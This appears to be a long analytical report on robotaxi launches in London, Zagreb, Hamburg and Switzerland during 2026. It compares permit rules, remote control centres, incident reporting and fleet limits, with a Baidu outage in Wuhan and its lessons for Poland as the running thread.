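Growth in taxi rides could limit drivers' losses for a while. If rides grew 10% a year, every 100 today would become 133 in three years. Robotaxis could then take 33 of those, a quarter of the market, without reducing the number left for drivers. If they took a larger share, drivers would lose work, unless the robotaxis attracted passengers who would not otherwise have taken a taxi.

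Urban's network would also make a city more dependent on robotaxis than their share of rides suggests. Urban describes an evening when demand is low after people have arrived, then jumps at ten or eleven, when they all want to go home. The cars in Wuhan stopped shortly before nine. In a Polish city that worked as Urban hopes, a failure at that hour would come before the rush, when few human drivers were on the road. Some drivers would switch on their apps when they saw prices rise. But Baidu's passengers in Wuhan could not reliably order rides again until August, and drivers who had found other jobs might not return to cover a four-month gap.

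Rzeczpospolita reports the objections of drivers in London, some of whom told the Financial Times that they might resort to minor sabotage, such as cutting in front of robotaxis, dirtying their sensors or causing small collisions to blame on the machine. Polish taxi drivers may feel differently. A Polish test car would film a deliberate collision, but the company would have to save the recording in time.

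### Safety and public trust

In an article for Spider's Web, Grabiec hopes that robotaxis will not reach Poland soon and admits to fearing them both as a passenger and as a pedestrian. The reasons include unreliable sensors, traffic violations and collisions. Grabiec also distrusts the companies' motives, since robotaxis need no raises and can run almost around the clock.

eGospodarka.pl's *Auta autonomiczne w Polsce* reports that 65% of Poles are afraid to hand control to a machine, and mentions unclear liability as one possible barrier. In the Clean Cities survey, at most 38% of Warsaw residents opposed autonomous vehicles. If the 65% also held for Warsaw, at least a quarter of its residents would be afraid to hand over control but not opposed to the cars.

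Researchers at the automotive institute PIMOT also found mixed views, according to Poland Insight's *Poles See Autonomous Vehicles as a Path to Safer Roads*. Poles increasingly expect automated vehicles to make roads safer and help older and disabled people get around, but they worry about losing control and about reliability. A breakdown could be especially hard on the disabled people these vehicles are meant to help. Some passengers in Wuhan were afraid to step out onto an expressway, and a passenger in a wheelchair might not have been able to get out at all. A service that advertises itself to disabled people should therefore be able to send someone to a stopped car quickly, and a licence could require it to prove this.

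The industry's case rests largely on human error. Jakub Faryś, president of the Polish Automotive Industry Association (PZPM), discussed fatigue and reckless driving in the Polskie Radio podcast *Pojazdy autonomiczne. "Algorytm będzie wymuszał jazdę zgodną z prawem"* ("Autonomous vehicles. 'The algorithm will enforce lawful driving'"). This is a good argument about speeding, but lawful driving is a stricter standard than it sounds. Polish law forbids drivers to stop on an expressway outside designated places and requires the driver of a broken-down car to get it off the carriageway. An algorithm that obeyed those rules could not simply stop in the fast lane during a server outage.

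The employers' union ZPP made a broader case for automated vehicles before the outage. *Transformacja w kierunku autonomicznego transportu w Polsce* (2025) presents them as a valuable market and as a way to make travel safer, more convenient and available to people who now lack transport. Robotaxis are poorly suited to the last of these aims, because people without transport often live in villages and small towns, while the business needs a large city. PostBus is trying a rural service in Switzerland, but with at most 25 cars and the backing of a public bus company. Robotaxis in Polish villages would probably need public funding too.

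ZPP also expects vehicles to avoid danger by exchanging data with each other and with road infrastructure. These links are separate from the connection to a control centre, and a warning about ice around the next bend could prevent a crash. But if cars rely on the links for ordinary driving, many cars can lose them at the same moment. The safe approach is to use the data as a supplement and build cars that can finish their trips without it.

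### The Chinese partners

Polish passengers may well order their first robotaxi through an app they know and get a car that depends on a Chinese company. Uber runs its Zagreb service with Pony.ai, Bolt has announced a partnership with the same company, and Lyft is bringing Baidu's cars to London. Rzeczpospolita describes the Chinese companies' experience at home as enormous and points to the millions of rides completed by Baidu's Apollo Go. Those rides are evidence that the cars can drive, but the same experience includes the Wuhan outage, which Baidu has not explained.

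The Act lets companies choose their supplier, regardless of which government could put pressure on that supplier. The KKPB could raise the issue of such pressure when it asks an applicant for more information about the risks. It could also ask whether another fleet already uses the same system, since Uber and Bolt might both bring Pony.ai's cars to Warsaw.

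## Robotaxis in London

Baidu began testing its Apollo Go cars on London's public roads on 28 July 2026, 119 days after the Wuhan outage, which the company still had not explained. The cars had safety operators on board and did not yet carry the public. On 3 September, Wayve and Uber became the first companies to sell robotaxi rides in the city, with a licensed driver at the wheel of every car. Waymo had hoped to offer driverless rides from the same month but did not have permission.

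| Companies | Plan for 2026 | Result by the autumn | Cars | Person on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve and Uber | Trials from spring, with the aim of having nobody on board | Paid rides since 3 September | Up to 15 | Licensed private hire driver |
| Waymo | Driverless public rides from September at the earliest | No permit by mid-September | About 24 in January | Test specialist |
| Baidu and Lyft | Tests, then a launch later in the year | Tests since 28 July, public rides postponed to 2027 | No firm number | Safety operator |

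### Apollo Go in Brent

The outage did not visibly slow Lyft. It went ahead with the tests it had promised in June, but its taxi app Freenow now gave 2027 instead of 2026 as the start of public rides. According to TechNode's *China’s Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026), the companies began in Brent, a borough with both urban and suburban roads, using Baidu's RT6. Uber, which has its own agreement with Baidu, also confirmed that Apollo Go cars were driving in London.

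Baidu presented the tests as the first by a Chinese automated vehicle in London's traffic. Its service in Wuhan had not yet recovered.

Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* adds that the 2027 date depends on regulatory approval. Neither outlet reports why the launch was delayed. The Wuhan outage may have contributed, but the British approval process is enough to explain the delay. Waymo's launch was also delayed, though Waymo had no outage in Wuhan.

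Baidu needed no special permit for the Brent tests. Connick explained the rules in a letter to the London Assembly on 23 June (*Automated passenger services permitting in London*, 2026). A company may test automated cars on public roads if it obeys existing traffic law. The cars must be roadworthy and insured, and a competent person with the right driving licence must be ready to take control. A government code of practice adds expectations, such as a safety case and contact with the local authorities and emergency services. The code is not binding, but a court may take a breach into account.

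So nobody in Britain had to ask Baidu what had failed in Wuhan before its cars set off. In Poland, the KKPB would at least have had to examine a risk analysis first. Britain's lack of such a requirement does little harm while a safety operator sits in each car. But *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guide for local authorities, makes clear that under the British code the person ready to take control may be outside the vehicle. If a company tested cars that way, a broken data link would cut off the safety driver as well.

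A test car can block a road even with a driver on board. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes passing one that was stuck in the middle of a single-lane one-way road, apparently because its software could not determine whether a parking car was in its way. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, does not name the company. The person at the wheel presumably let the software try to solve the problem, since that is the point of a test, but the cars behind had to wait.

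### Paid rides with a driver

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed Wayve's cars in early August (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). The service opened four weeks later. Passengers who order one of several standard types of Uber ride may get a Wayve car at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before the Wayve car arrives. The cars can travel within London, except to its airports (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

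Wayve (2026) called this the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK, but legally it is closer to a minicab service. TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat and remains responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. A Bloomberg journalist who tried the service found the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel.

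Since 15 May, companies have been able to apply for a permit to operate without a driver. The first stage examines whether the car can drive itself safely, and no operator in London had completed it by early September. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, concludes that the reason for the driver is legal, not technical. This is only partly right, because the permit depends on the car's technical ability. Popa does not establish whether Wayve's system would have passed the examination.

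Uber's head of product, Wendy Lee, told AFP that Uber and Wayve would "start off small" and expand gradually (*Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, Hürriyet Daily News). The risk of many cars stopping at once will become serious only if the companies add cars and remove the drivers.

Waymo wanted to begin without drivers in London but had to wait because it lacked permission. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company opened services in four more American cities in the first half of September, so it was hardly short of cars or staff.

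TfL had not yet published guidance on when it would consent to a driverless service. Its director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said in July that she did not think TfL was "in a rush" to do so. In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blames infighting at TfL, technical hiccups and a power struggle in City Hall. Kersley does not list the Wuhan outage as a cause, and TfL is not on record as citing it as a reason to wait.

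### The road to a driverless permit

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the government does not expect all of it to take effect until the second half of 2027. Under the full Act, one company answers for the driving system, and a "no user-in-charge operator" must detect and deal with problems during journeys with nobody in the driving seat. A third company may hold the permit for the passenger service, or one company can take on all three roles.

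The government brought forward the part on passenger permits so that small driverless services could start earlier. Until the rest takes effect, the pilots rely partly on older laws. An applicant has to get through these steps:

1. The Vehicle Certification Agency examines the driving system. If it is satisfied, it issues a special order that exempts the cars from rules they cannot obey, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The transport secretary can then list the cars as self-driving.
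2. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) examines the operator and the passenger service. It also consults the road authorities and emergency services that the service would substantially affect.
3. The DVSA asks TfL for its consent.
4. If TfL agrees, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit.

The Department for Transport published the requirements in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) on 31 March. Police in Wuhan received the first calls about stopped cars that same day, when it was almost 2 p.m. in London, so the guidance cannot be a response to the outage. The regulations on permits took effect on 15 May, but the government had consulted on them the previous summer.

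The department can change its guidance at any time in response to new applications and deployments, and it can attach conditions to individual permits. It could therefore apply the lessons of Wuhan without waiting for Parliament.

### Remote staff and lost connections

The British requirements cover control centres, which the Polish Act does not mention. An applicant must describe its remote operations and state where the staff will work. It must also supply evidence on the delay, capacity and coverage of the data link, and on what happens when the link fails. Assessors then visit to check whether staff follow the procedures for detecting and handling faults.

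Remote staff may only advise the car, so in a British pilot Baidu could not use remote drivers the way it did in Wuhan. The restriction reduces the danger that a connection fails while somebody is steering over it, but it also makes a stranded fleet harder to rescue. Once the connection returns, staff cannot steer the cars out of the way remotely, so the cars have to drive off by themselves or somebody has to fetch them.

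Operators must plan for power cuts, bad weather and fires at the control centre. They should also "consider the need for" backup data centres, but they are not required to build them. A company could decide that it does not need any, though it would have to defend that decision to the DVSA.

The department does not specify where a car must stop when it loses its connection, but it requires the driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and to drive without anybody controlling or monitoring it. A careful driver would not stop in the fast lane of a motorway because their phone lost its signal, so a car that stopped there because it lost its connection should fail the assessment. The comparison would be much less clear if the car's own sensors or computers had failed.

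The department expects more detailed evidence on cybersecurity and the protection of control centres from companies with riskier deployments, and it names the number of vehicles as one factor that can increase the risk. It applies this higher standard only to security, although a larger fleet can also make an accidental server failure more serious. The guidance does not limit how many cars may depend on one server or set a time within which an operator must clear them from the road.

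### Police, firefighters and stuck cars

In Wuhan, police had to go from car to car helping passengers out. A British applicant must have an incident management plan that covers this kind of work. The plan must set out whom the emergency services should call, how they can get into a car and how they can stop it from moving off. It must also cover how to move a car in an emergency, even a damaged one, how to free trapped passengers and how to get them to their destinations.

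The government published separate guidance for the people who would deal with a stuck car. According to Highways News' *No safety driver required*, the guidance is also for traffic officers and vehicle inspectors. Digital Policy Alert notes that the permit regulations let the authorities share technical details, such as a vehicle's isolation points, with emergency crews. Firefighters need to know these points before cutting into an electric car.

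All this could work well for one stuck car, but an otherwise good plan might not say how the operator would handle 50. Suppose an operator has five recovery crews that each need half an hour per car. They would clear 30 cars in three hours. If Uber and Lyft each ran 30 driverless Baidu cars and shared those crews, each company's plan might look adequate if the DVSA read it separately. But a fault in Baidu's system could stop all 60 cars, and clearing them would take six hours.

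In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee heard of "disjointed interactions with emergency services" and found no convincing proposals from operators for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. A control centre failure would make both problems worse, because the passenger's emergency button usually connects to the same centre.

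### Reporting an outage

A company would almost certainly have to tell British regulators about a Wuhan-type outage soon after it happened. It would have to report any collision, or any dangerous event that could reasonably have led to one, within 24 hours. A car stopped in the fast lane of an expressway at night surely qualifies. If the outage suspended the service without endangering anybody, the company would still have to report it "without unreasonable delay".

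The British reporting rules have a clear advantage over the German ones, which don't plainly require operators to report a mass stop, and over the Polish ones, under which a company might not have to mention it for almost three years. British operators must also report a failure to reach a minimal risk condition, but this may not cover a car that makes a controlled stop in its lane, because the car may have reached that condition.

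The permit holder must also investigate incidents, analyse their causes and draw lessons from them. The DVSA can demand the report, so it should learn far more about an incident in London than the public has learned about the Wuhan outage. Londoners might not learn as much. The government wants the public to be able to scrutinise the pilots, but it was still working out how to report on them when it published the guidance.

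After a serious failure, the DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit without the holder's agreement. It must first notify TfL and consider TfL's views, but TfL cannot veto the decision or suspend a service itself. If 60 robotaxis blocked the Thames bridges, TfL, which is responsible for keeping London's traffic moving, would have to ask the DVSA to suspend the service.

### Baidu's plan for 2027

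Lyft and Baidu showed an RT6 at a demonstration in London on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that they want to run cars without drivers on board during 2027 but have no launch date. Tessier's *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* (2026) also says they aim for a driverless commercial launch in 2027.

The companies now talk about smaller fleets. In December 2025 Lyft spoke of expanding to hundreds of cars in London. By October, Freenow's UK manager, Danny O'Gorman, spoke of perhaps tens of vehicles over the next year or two, and said the companies had not settled on a figure. A fleet of that size could block a few important junctions but not a whole city. O'Gorman's estimate does not appear to include Uber's Baidu cars, which would add to the total.

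Baidu's record in Wuhan could matter when the companies apply. A permit applicant must be "of good repute", and the DVSA may consider the applicant's experience of running services abroad and whether another authority has suspended its permits. Chinese authorities kept Baidu's Wuhan service suspended for months. It is unclear whether they formally suspended a permit, but the DVSA would have reason to ask about the suspension either way.

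The test might not cover Baidu, however, because it applies to the applicant. Lyft is due to run the daily operations, so Freenow or Lyft could apply for the passenger permit and name Baidu only as a supplier. The examination of the driving system is a better opportunity to question Baidu, because somebody has to submit a safety case for its software. An assessor can ask how the same system behaved when it failed in Wuhan and what has changed since. If Baidu will not explain this even in confidence, the assessor has a good reason to refuse approval.

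#### A Chinese supplier

British officials can examine the data security of a Chinese supplier under rules that apply to every operator. An applicant must assess itself against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security authority. It must show that it stores data in secure places and may have to provide a diagram of how information flows between the cars and the remote staff. It must also assess the risk posed by every role in its control centres, including whether someone in that role can see through the cars' cameras, talk to passengers or override safety systems.

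These requirements would reveal whether Baidu's London cars depended on servers or staff in China, but would not by themselves prohibit this. Germany requires remote drivers to work inside the country, while the British security requirements specify only an "appropriate" location. An official could reasonably decide that a centre in Beijing is inappropriate for cars in London, but a clear rule would avoid disputes over the matter.

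Connick's letter does not discuss Chinese operators or the Wuhan outage, but neither subject came up in the three committee questions it answers. Lyft's control of daily operations partly addresses the security concern, but a Baidu engineer who can repair a car's software remotely can probably also stop the car. The DVSA would need to know exactly what access Baidu keeps.

### London or Whitehall

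TfL has six weeks to answer when the DVSA asks for its consent, and it can only say yes or no. A refusal ends the application, and the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal. But if TfL misses the deadline or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed.

TfL does not have to judge whether a car can drive itself. The Act otherwise lets it choose its own criteria, and the government's guide suggests the number of vehicles as one. A company that later wants to add cars will generally need TfL's consent again. TfL could therefore agree to 20 driverless cars and refuse the next 80 until the operator had shown that it could clear a stalled fleet. It could also count Uber's and Lyft's Baidu cars together. Since TfL cannot attach conditions to its consent, it would have to make such demands before it receives the formal request.

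The Assembly's committee wants TfL to have more power than this. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw the permits and limit fleets once the full rules take effect. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also seeking more powers. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, finds the committee's case persuasive, and Wolmar also wants more local accountability.

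Connick defended the existing arrangement in June. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, had recommended national permits for consistency and expertise. Connick added that taxi licensing is poorly suited to cars without drivers. The government had no plans to change the roles but would keep them under review.

Connick is right about the technical examination, because 30 councils should not each have to work out whether Baidu's software is safe. The argument is weaker for fleet limits, because TfL knows more than a national agency does about London's streets, recovery crews and traffic, which determine how many stopped cars the city can cope with. TfL already has much of the control it needs over fleet size through its consent. It would gain more from publishing clear criteria soon than from waiting for new powers, but it would still be unable to halt a service that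 had gone wrong.

For evidence from abroad, the committee looked to San Francisco, an easier case to learn from than Wuhan because its officials can testify. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran the city's transport agency when robotaxis arrived and who questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee also doubted that results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads. In the foreword, committee chair Caroline Russell warns of hesitant cars and congestion but does not mention Wuhan.

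In a YouGov survey of Londoners for the city government, 42% opposed the introduction of robotaxis, the London Assembly reports. Concerns included road danger (41%) and system or technical failure (39%). The concern about failure may come from general experience with computers rather than from news of the Wuhan outage.

On 3 December the London Assembly asked the mayor and TfL to study a different use of the technology, led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). That might ease congestion more than thousands of separate taxis would. London would still need a plan for a control centre failure, because an automated bus can also lose its connection, and a stopped bus is harder to get around than a stopped taxi.

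## Robotaxi launches on the Continent from April to December 2026

Zagreb has had a paid robotaxi service since 8 April 2026, eight days after the Wuhan outage. The Croatian company Verne runs it with a driving system from China's Pony.ai, and Uber began taking bookings in August. A trained operator rides in every car that carries paying passengers. In September Verne also began to run cars with nobody at the wheel, but only as a test. Services elsewhere on the Continent were less advanced. The driverless services promised for 2026 in Zagreb and Hamburg slipped to 2027 or later.

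### Who was first

News reports call several of these services "Europe's first" because some use the term for paid rides and others for rides without a driver. The table separates the two and includes London for comparison.

| Service | Start in 2026 | Paid rides | Person at the wheel | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, Verne's app | 8 April | Yes | Trained operator | Customers from a waiting list |
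| Hamburg, MOIA | July | Unclear | Safety monitor | Participants in a pilot |
| Zagreb, Uber's app | August | Yes | Licensed operator | Uber customers |
| London, Wayve and Uber | 3 September | Yes | Licensed driver | Uber customers |
| Zagreb, Verne's driverless tests | 10 September | No | Nobody | Invited passengers |

Verne's service is the strongest candidate for Europe's first paid robotaxi service. *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* (Matanović, 2026) attributes to the companies themselves the claim that its September tests were the first of their kind on Europe's public roads. None of the services in the table sold rides without a driver.

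*Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026) reports that passengers book the driverless rides through Uber, but this is almost certainly wrong. Matanović and *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (Poslovni dnevnik, 2026) both reported a day earlier that nobody could order these rides in either app. *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (Avto-magazin, 2026) adds that the cars carried only invited passengers.

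The April launch was also limited to early users from a waiting list, according to Total Croatia News' *Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service Rolls Out in Zagreb*, although Pony.ai announced that members of the public could book and pay for rides. A month later, the news agency AFP still described the customers as a select number, in The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026).

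### A small service at a low price

Verne started with about ten cars. AFP reported 10 in early May, while DPA's *Croatia gets Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) gave 11. Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, told a Croatian newspaper that there were 30 by October (Pavić, 2026, *Iskušali smo robotaksi*). At launch, the service covered about 90 square kilometres, including the airport and key parts of the city, Just Auto reported.

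Few people have used Verne's service so far. It had completed more than 5,000 rides by 13 October, according to the Croatian news agency HINA (Mrazović 2026, *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*). That is about 27 rides a day, or fewer than three per car even if the fleet never grew beyond ten cars. Baidu's Apollo Go provided 5,000 driverless rides every three and a half hours in the first quarter of 2026. Pejković told Pavić that more than 10,000 people were waiting to join Verne. At 27 rides a day, giving each of them one ride would take just over a year.

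Passengers in Zagreb paid an introductory price of €1.99 per ride, according to DPA. The University of St. Gallen's *Robotaxis* (2026), a survey of the European market, puts the price of automated ride-hailing in the United States at $5 to $10 per kilometre. At that rate, €1.99 would buy less than half a kilometre. If all 5,000 rides had cost €1.99, Verne would have taken in about €10,000, which can hardly have covered the wages of the operators in the cars. Investors have put more than €150 million into the company, according to Pejković. The service is commercial because passengers pay, but its fares are no basis for judging whether the business can support itself.

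Even a fleet of 30 might cause a problem like the one in Wuhan, since a driver in Zagreb may be as likely to come across a robotaxi as a driver in Wuhan was before the outage. Thirty cars in 90 square kilometres make one car for every three square kilometres. Baidu had perhaps 500 to 1,000 cars in Wuhan and a service area of more than 3,000 square kilometres, or one car for every three to six. These are rough averages, since cars gather where passengers are and Verne may have enlarged its area since April.

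Far fewer cars could stop together than in Wuhan. If the same share of the fleet failed, between a tenth and a fifth, three to six cars would stop in Zagreb. In the paid service, the operators on board could drive them away within minutes.

Pejković wants to keep the fleet limited for now. He told Pavić that Verne would learn as much as possible and adapt to the city and its customers before growing, rather than put a hundred cars into a city and then work out what to do with them. He described this as a business principle, not a lesson from Wuhan, but it is also a sensible precaution against a mass stop.

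According to Pejković, more than 90% of passengers give their ride four or five stars, and people who swear they will never get into a robotaxi change their minds drastically after one trip. Both claims may be true, but they cover only people who chose to ride, many of them after joining a waiting list, and leave out those too afraid to try. The ratings also cover rides with an operator at the wheel, so they do not show how passengers would feel if the car stopped and nobody was there to explain why.

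### Driverless to the airport

Verne and Pony.ai began testing some cars without an operator inside on 10 September. The tests run on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters in the Buzin business district and Zagreb's airport. The software makes every driving decision while Verne's staff watch remotely, Matanović reports. The companies planned to extend the tests to the paid service's whole area over the following months.

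Several journalists tried the cars in October. Pavić's trip took about 17 minutes. The car does not move until all its doors are closed and the passenger has fastened the seat belt and slid a white dot across a small screen. Mrazović reports that the car obeyed traffic lights, respected pedestrian crossings and never braked sharply. Vitas (2026) rode in the rain and also found the car's behaviour flawless, as reported in *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača*.

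Euronews' *Look, no hands* (2026) followed on 18 October. Its reporter also rode without a driver, in what the headline calls "Europe's first robotaxi". The introduction describes Uber's service as "up and running in Zagreb". It was running, but with an operator in the car, so a hurried reader could easily think the reporter's driverless ride was available to anyone in Zagreb.

These accounts are good evidence that the car can handle an ordinary trip, even in wet weather, but they show little about rare failures. Verne chose the route, and a few uneventful trips would be likely even if the car got stuck once in every hundred trips. The figures Verne gave HINA also leave out how often operators in the paid service had to take over, which would be more useful than star ratings for judging whether the cars are ready to drive alone.

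According to Vitas, Verne's test cars may not exceed 80 km/h, so the software avoids the bypass and takes the ordinary road towards Velika Gorica. Whether or not anybody intended it, the limit keeps the driverless cars off the fast roads where a sudden stop during an outage would do the most harm.

Mrazović reports that the car can reach 130 km/h. If Verne raised the limit, the bypass would become the natural route to the airport. A vehicle that hits a stopped robotaxi at 130 km/h carries more than two and a half times as much kinetic energy as it would at 80 km/h.

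### The operations centre

Every Verne car is connected to an operations centre. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told HINA that this allows direct communication if something unforeseen happens. He did not tell the agency how many cars one member of staff watches or what a car does if the connection fails, which would be the two most important facts about the centre for a driverless service.

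In the paid service, the answers matter less because each car has its own operator. Without those operators, the number of remote staff could fall sharply. At Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant for every 43 cars, one person could cover Verne's whole fleet of 30. That might be enough on an ordinary day, but if all 30 cars needed help at once and each took three minutes, the last passenger would wait an hour and a half.

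A broken connection could also affect the route. According to Mrazović, the system accounts for weather, road conditions and closed streets when it plans a trip. A car cannot detect a closure on the other side of the city, so at least some of this information must arrive over the network. A car that lost its connection could still follow its planned route, but it might reach a street that had closed in the meantime, where it would probably need help.

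Zagreb also has trams, and Cindrić said that the company had mapped every tram track in the area, along with every sign, crossing and cycle path. This should help the car choose where to stop. A tram cannot steer around a robotaxi stopped on its track, as a bus sometimes can, so the trams behind it have to wait too. One badly placed car could therefore delay far more people than those in the cars queued behind it. A car that loses its connection on a street with trams should clear the tracks before it stops.

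Verne depends on Pony.ai for the software that would have to do this. Cindrić told HINA that Verne would not develop its own driving system, because all such systems would soon be more or less alike. The company wants to concentrate on what passengers do during the trip, such as watching films. It has changed suppliers before, from Mobileye to Pony.ai, according to The Next Web (2026), but changing suppliers would not help during an outage. Pejković told Vitas that Pony.ai's technology had suited Chinese cities, which have different laws and driving habits, and that adapting it to Zagreb took some time.

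Systems that drive equally well can fail differently. When its server goes down, one may keep driving while another stops in the lane. A company that buys its driving system should therefore compare how the candidates behave without their servers, and ask whether its own staff could still move the cars.

#### The steering wheel

The Arcfox cars still have a steering wheel and pedals because the rules require them. Verne's own two-seater, which has neither, was not yet in service when Uber's bookings began in August, as *Zagreb piše zgodovino, toda volan mora za zdaj ostati* ("Zagreb makes history, but the steering wheel has to stay for now") reported. Cindrić said in October that Verne was still working on the two-seater and that the regulations it would need did not exist.

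Verne has drawn €89.7 million from Croatia's EU-supported recovery plan to develop the two-seater. A government agency is assessing how much of the promised work the company has done, and Pejković has offered to repay all the money if necessary. He told HINA that the paid service does not use this money.

The delay helps the people who would have to clear the road after an outage, while passengers lose little more than some novelty. A police officer or a Verne employee who gets into a stalled Arcfox may be able to drive it away, but a two-seater with no controls would need a remote command, a plug-in device or a tow truck.

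### Zagreb's streets and the city's rules

When the service opened, Verne hoped to remove the operators by the end of 2026, Total Croatia News reported. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) gives a less definite target, "as soon as possible", subject to regulatory approval. By October, Pejković was promising a driverless service for the public in 2027. Verne planned first to extend the driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres across Zagreb and let its own employees use them.

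Using employees as the first regular passengers is a good way to find faults, because they can report problems in detail and know whom to call if a car stops. But they are less likely than ordinary customers to panic, misunderstand an instruction or step out into traffic. Successful rides with employees therefore do not show that the service can look after a frightened customer.

Antunović (2026) reported on 3 December in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* that Zagreb must still amend a city ordinance before anyone can sell rides without an operator. The administration of Mayor Tomislav Tomašević does not propose to confine automated vehicles to particular roads or districts. According to the headline, he is opening almost all the streets to them.

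When Baidu's cars returned in Wuhan, they kept mostly to suburban roads. Zagreb would start with far fewer cars, so it has less reason to keep them out of particular streets. Keeping them out of the centre could also make the service much less useful, since many people want to go there.

Limiting the number of driverless cars, or testing how fast Verne can clear several disconnected cars from a tram line, would suit the risk better than banning the cars from certain streets. The test would cost little with 30 cars, but it would be harder to demand once thousands of people relied on the service.

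### Hamburg, Berlin and the St. Gallen report

In July, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA began a service in Hamburg that *The challenges companies face to launch robotaxis in Europe* (Lahiri, 2026) calls its first actual pilot with passengers. S&P Global had already described vehicles there as carrying passengers, so the July launch may have opened an existing test to more people. Safety monitors remain behind the wheel.

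S&P Global had also reported that a fully driverless service should follow by 2026. Lahiri considers it highly unlikely that Volkswagen will get approval for one before 2027, partly because German rules require a trained monitor in public tests. That rule cannot fully explain the delay, because German law has allowed regular driverless services since 2021 if the authorities approve the vehicle and the area. MOIA still needs monitors because it does not yet have those approvals.

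The University of St. Gallen explains who does what in the Hamburg project, which is called ALIKE:

| Task | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division and HOLON |
| Sensors and driving software | Mobileye |
| Integration and software for shared rides | MOIA |
| Operation | MOIA and Hamburger Hochbahn, the city's bus and underground company |
| Booking | The apps of MOIA and the public transport network |
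| Oversight and funding | City of Hamburg |

If the control centre failed, Hochbahn could send staff or a replacement bus to stranded passengers, which a start-up could not easily do, because it already runs a large transport network. But passengers share the vehicles, so each stopped vehicle would strand more people. If a vehicle stood in the road with no connection, the fault could lie with Mobileye's software, MOIA's system or the mobile network. The partners would need to agree beforehand who may order the vehicle to move.

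Robert Henrich, the head of Hochbahn, told the university's researchers that success depends on seamlessly integrating the vehicle, the driving system, the control centre and the way staff work. He is right that these belong together, but close integration can also let a fault in one stop the others. The vehicles should therefore still be able to reach a safe place when the rest of the system is down.

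While the tests continue, each vehicle has a monitor on board, so there is effectively one vehicle per supervisor. As in Zagreb, the more important number is how many vehicles a remote supervisor will watch once the monitors leave, and German law sets no maximum.

MOIA had also planned passenger trials in Berlin with the transport company BVG for the first half of 2026. In the summer, the University of St. Gallen still listed Berlin among MOIA's expansion plans, along with Oslo and Los Angeles, and described MOIA's vehicles as in pre-series production. Under these plans, the driving system used in Hamburg could be running in three more cities within a few years, so the authorities in those cities should hear quickly about any fault found in Hamburg.

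#### Mobileye's interest

The University of St. Gallen's report is also titled *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026*. Mobileye supplies the Hamburg project, lost Verne as a customer and competes with the Chinese companies whose arrival the report discusses. The report recommends a "European Way" built on strict regulation and close ties to public transport. Mobileye has a commercial interest in that model because the Hamburg project is a leading example of it.

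The recommendation may still be right. A public transport company has good reason to care about blocked streets, because its buses get stuck in them. The report's description of the market is less suspect than its advice. The report finds that Europe has more robotaxi projects than any other region, but that most are small, cover limited areas and exclude the public.

The report's forecast was more hopeful, with several large services appearing in Europe between 2026 and 2027 if current trends continued. The report also cites an estimate that the number of robotaxis worldwide would grow from about 8,000 to 18,000 during 2026. By autumn 2026, the paid services in Zagreb and London had at most 45 cars between them, or one in every 400 of the estimated 18,000.

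### Munich and eastern Switzerland

Uber and Momenta had planned to start tests in Munich in 2026. AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb* describes the August launch as the first time anyone in Europe could book an automated car with Uber, so Uber had not sold automated rides in Munich before then.

Munich has attracted other companies too. Waymo is preparing to run driverless cars there and in London, according to Matanović. Uber also has a partnership with Autobrains, a developer of driving software. Lahiri cites this and Uber's partnership with Wayve as competition for carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz. If several companies started in Munich, a fault in one driving system would stop fewer cars at once, and passengers could still use the other fleets. But this advantage would disappear if all the fleets used the same mobile network and it failed.

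The Swiss project is the best test of whether the Wuhan outage affected robotaxi plans on the Continent, because PostBus uses Baidu's cars. TechNode reported road tests under way in June, more than two months after the outage, so PostBus had not abandoned the project. According to the University of St. Gallen's summer survey, Baidu also planned to expand in Europe during 2026.

PostBus had planned to run its first cars without safety drivers later in 2026, if they met its safety and quality requirements. It probably had no driverless passenger service by 20 October, because Pavić wrote that day that people could not ride without a driver anywhere in Europe outside Croatia. Because Baidu is the supplier, PostBus's requirements should include an explanation from Baidu, at least in confidence, of what happened in Wuhan.

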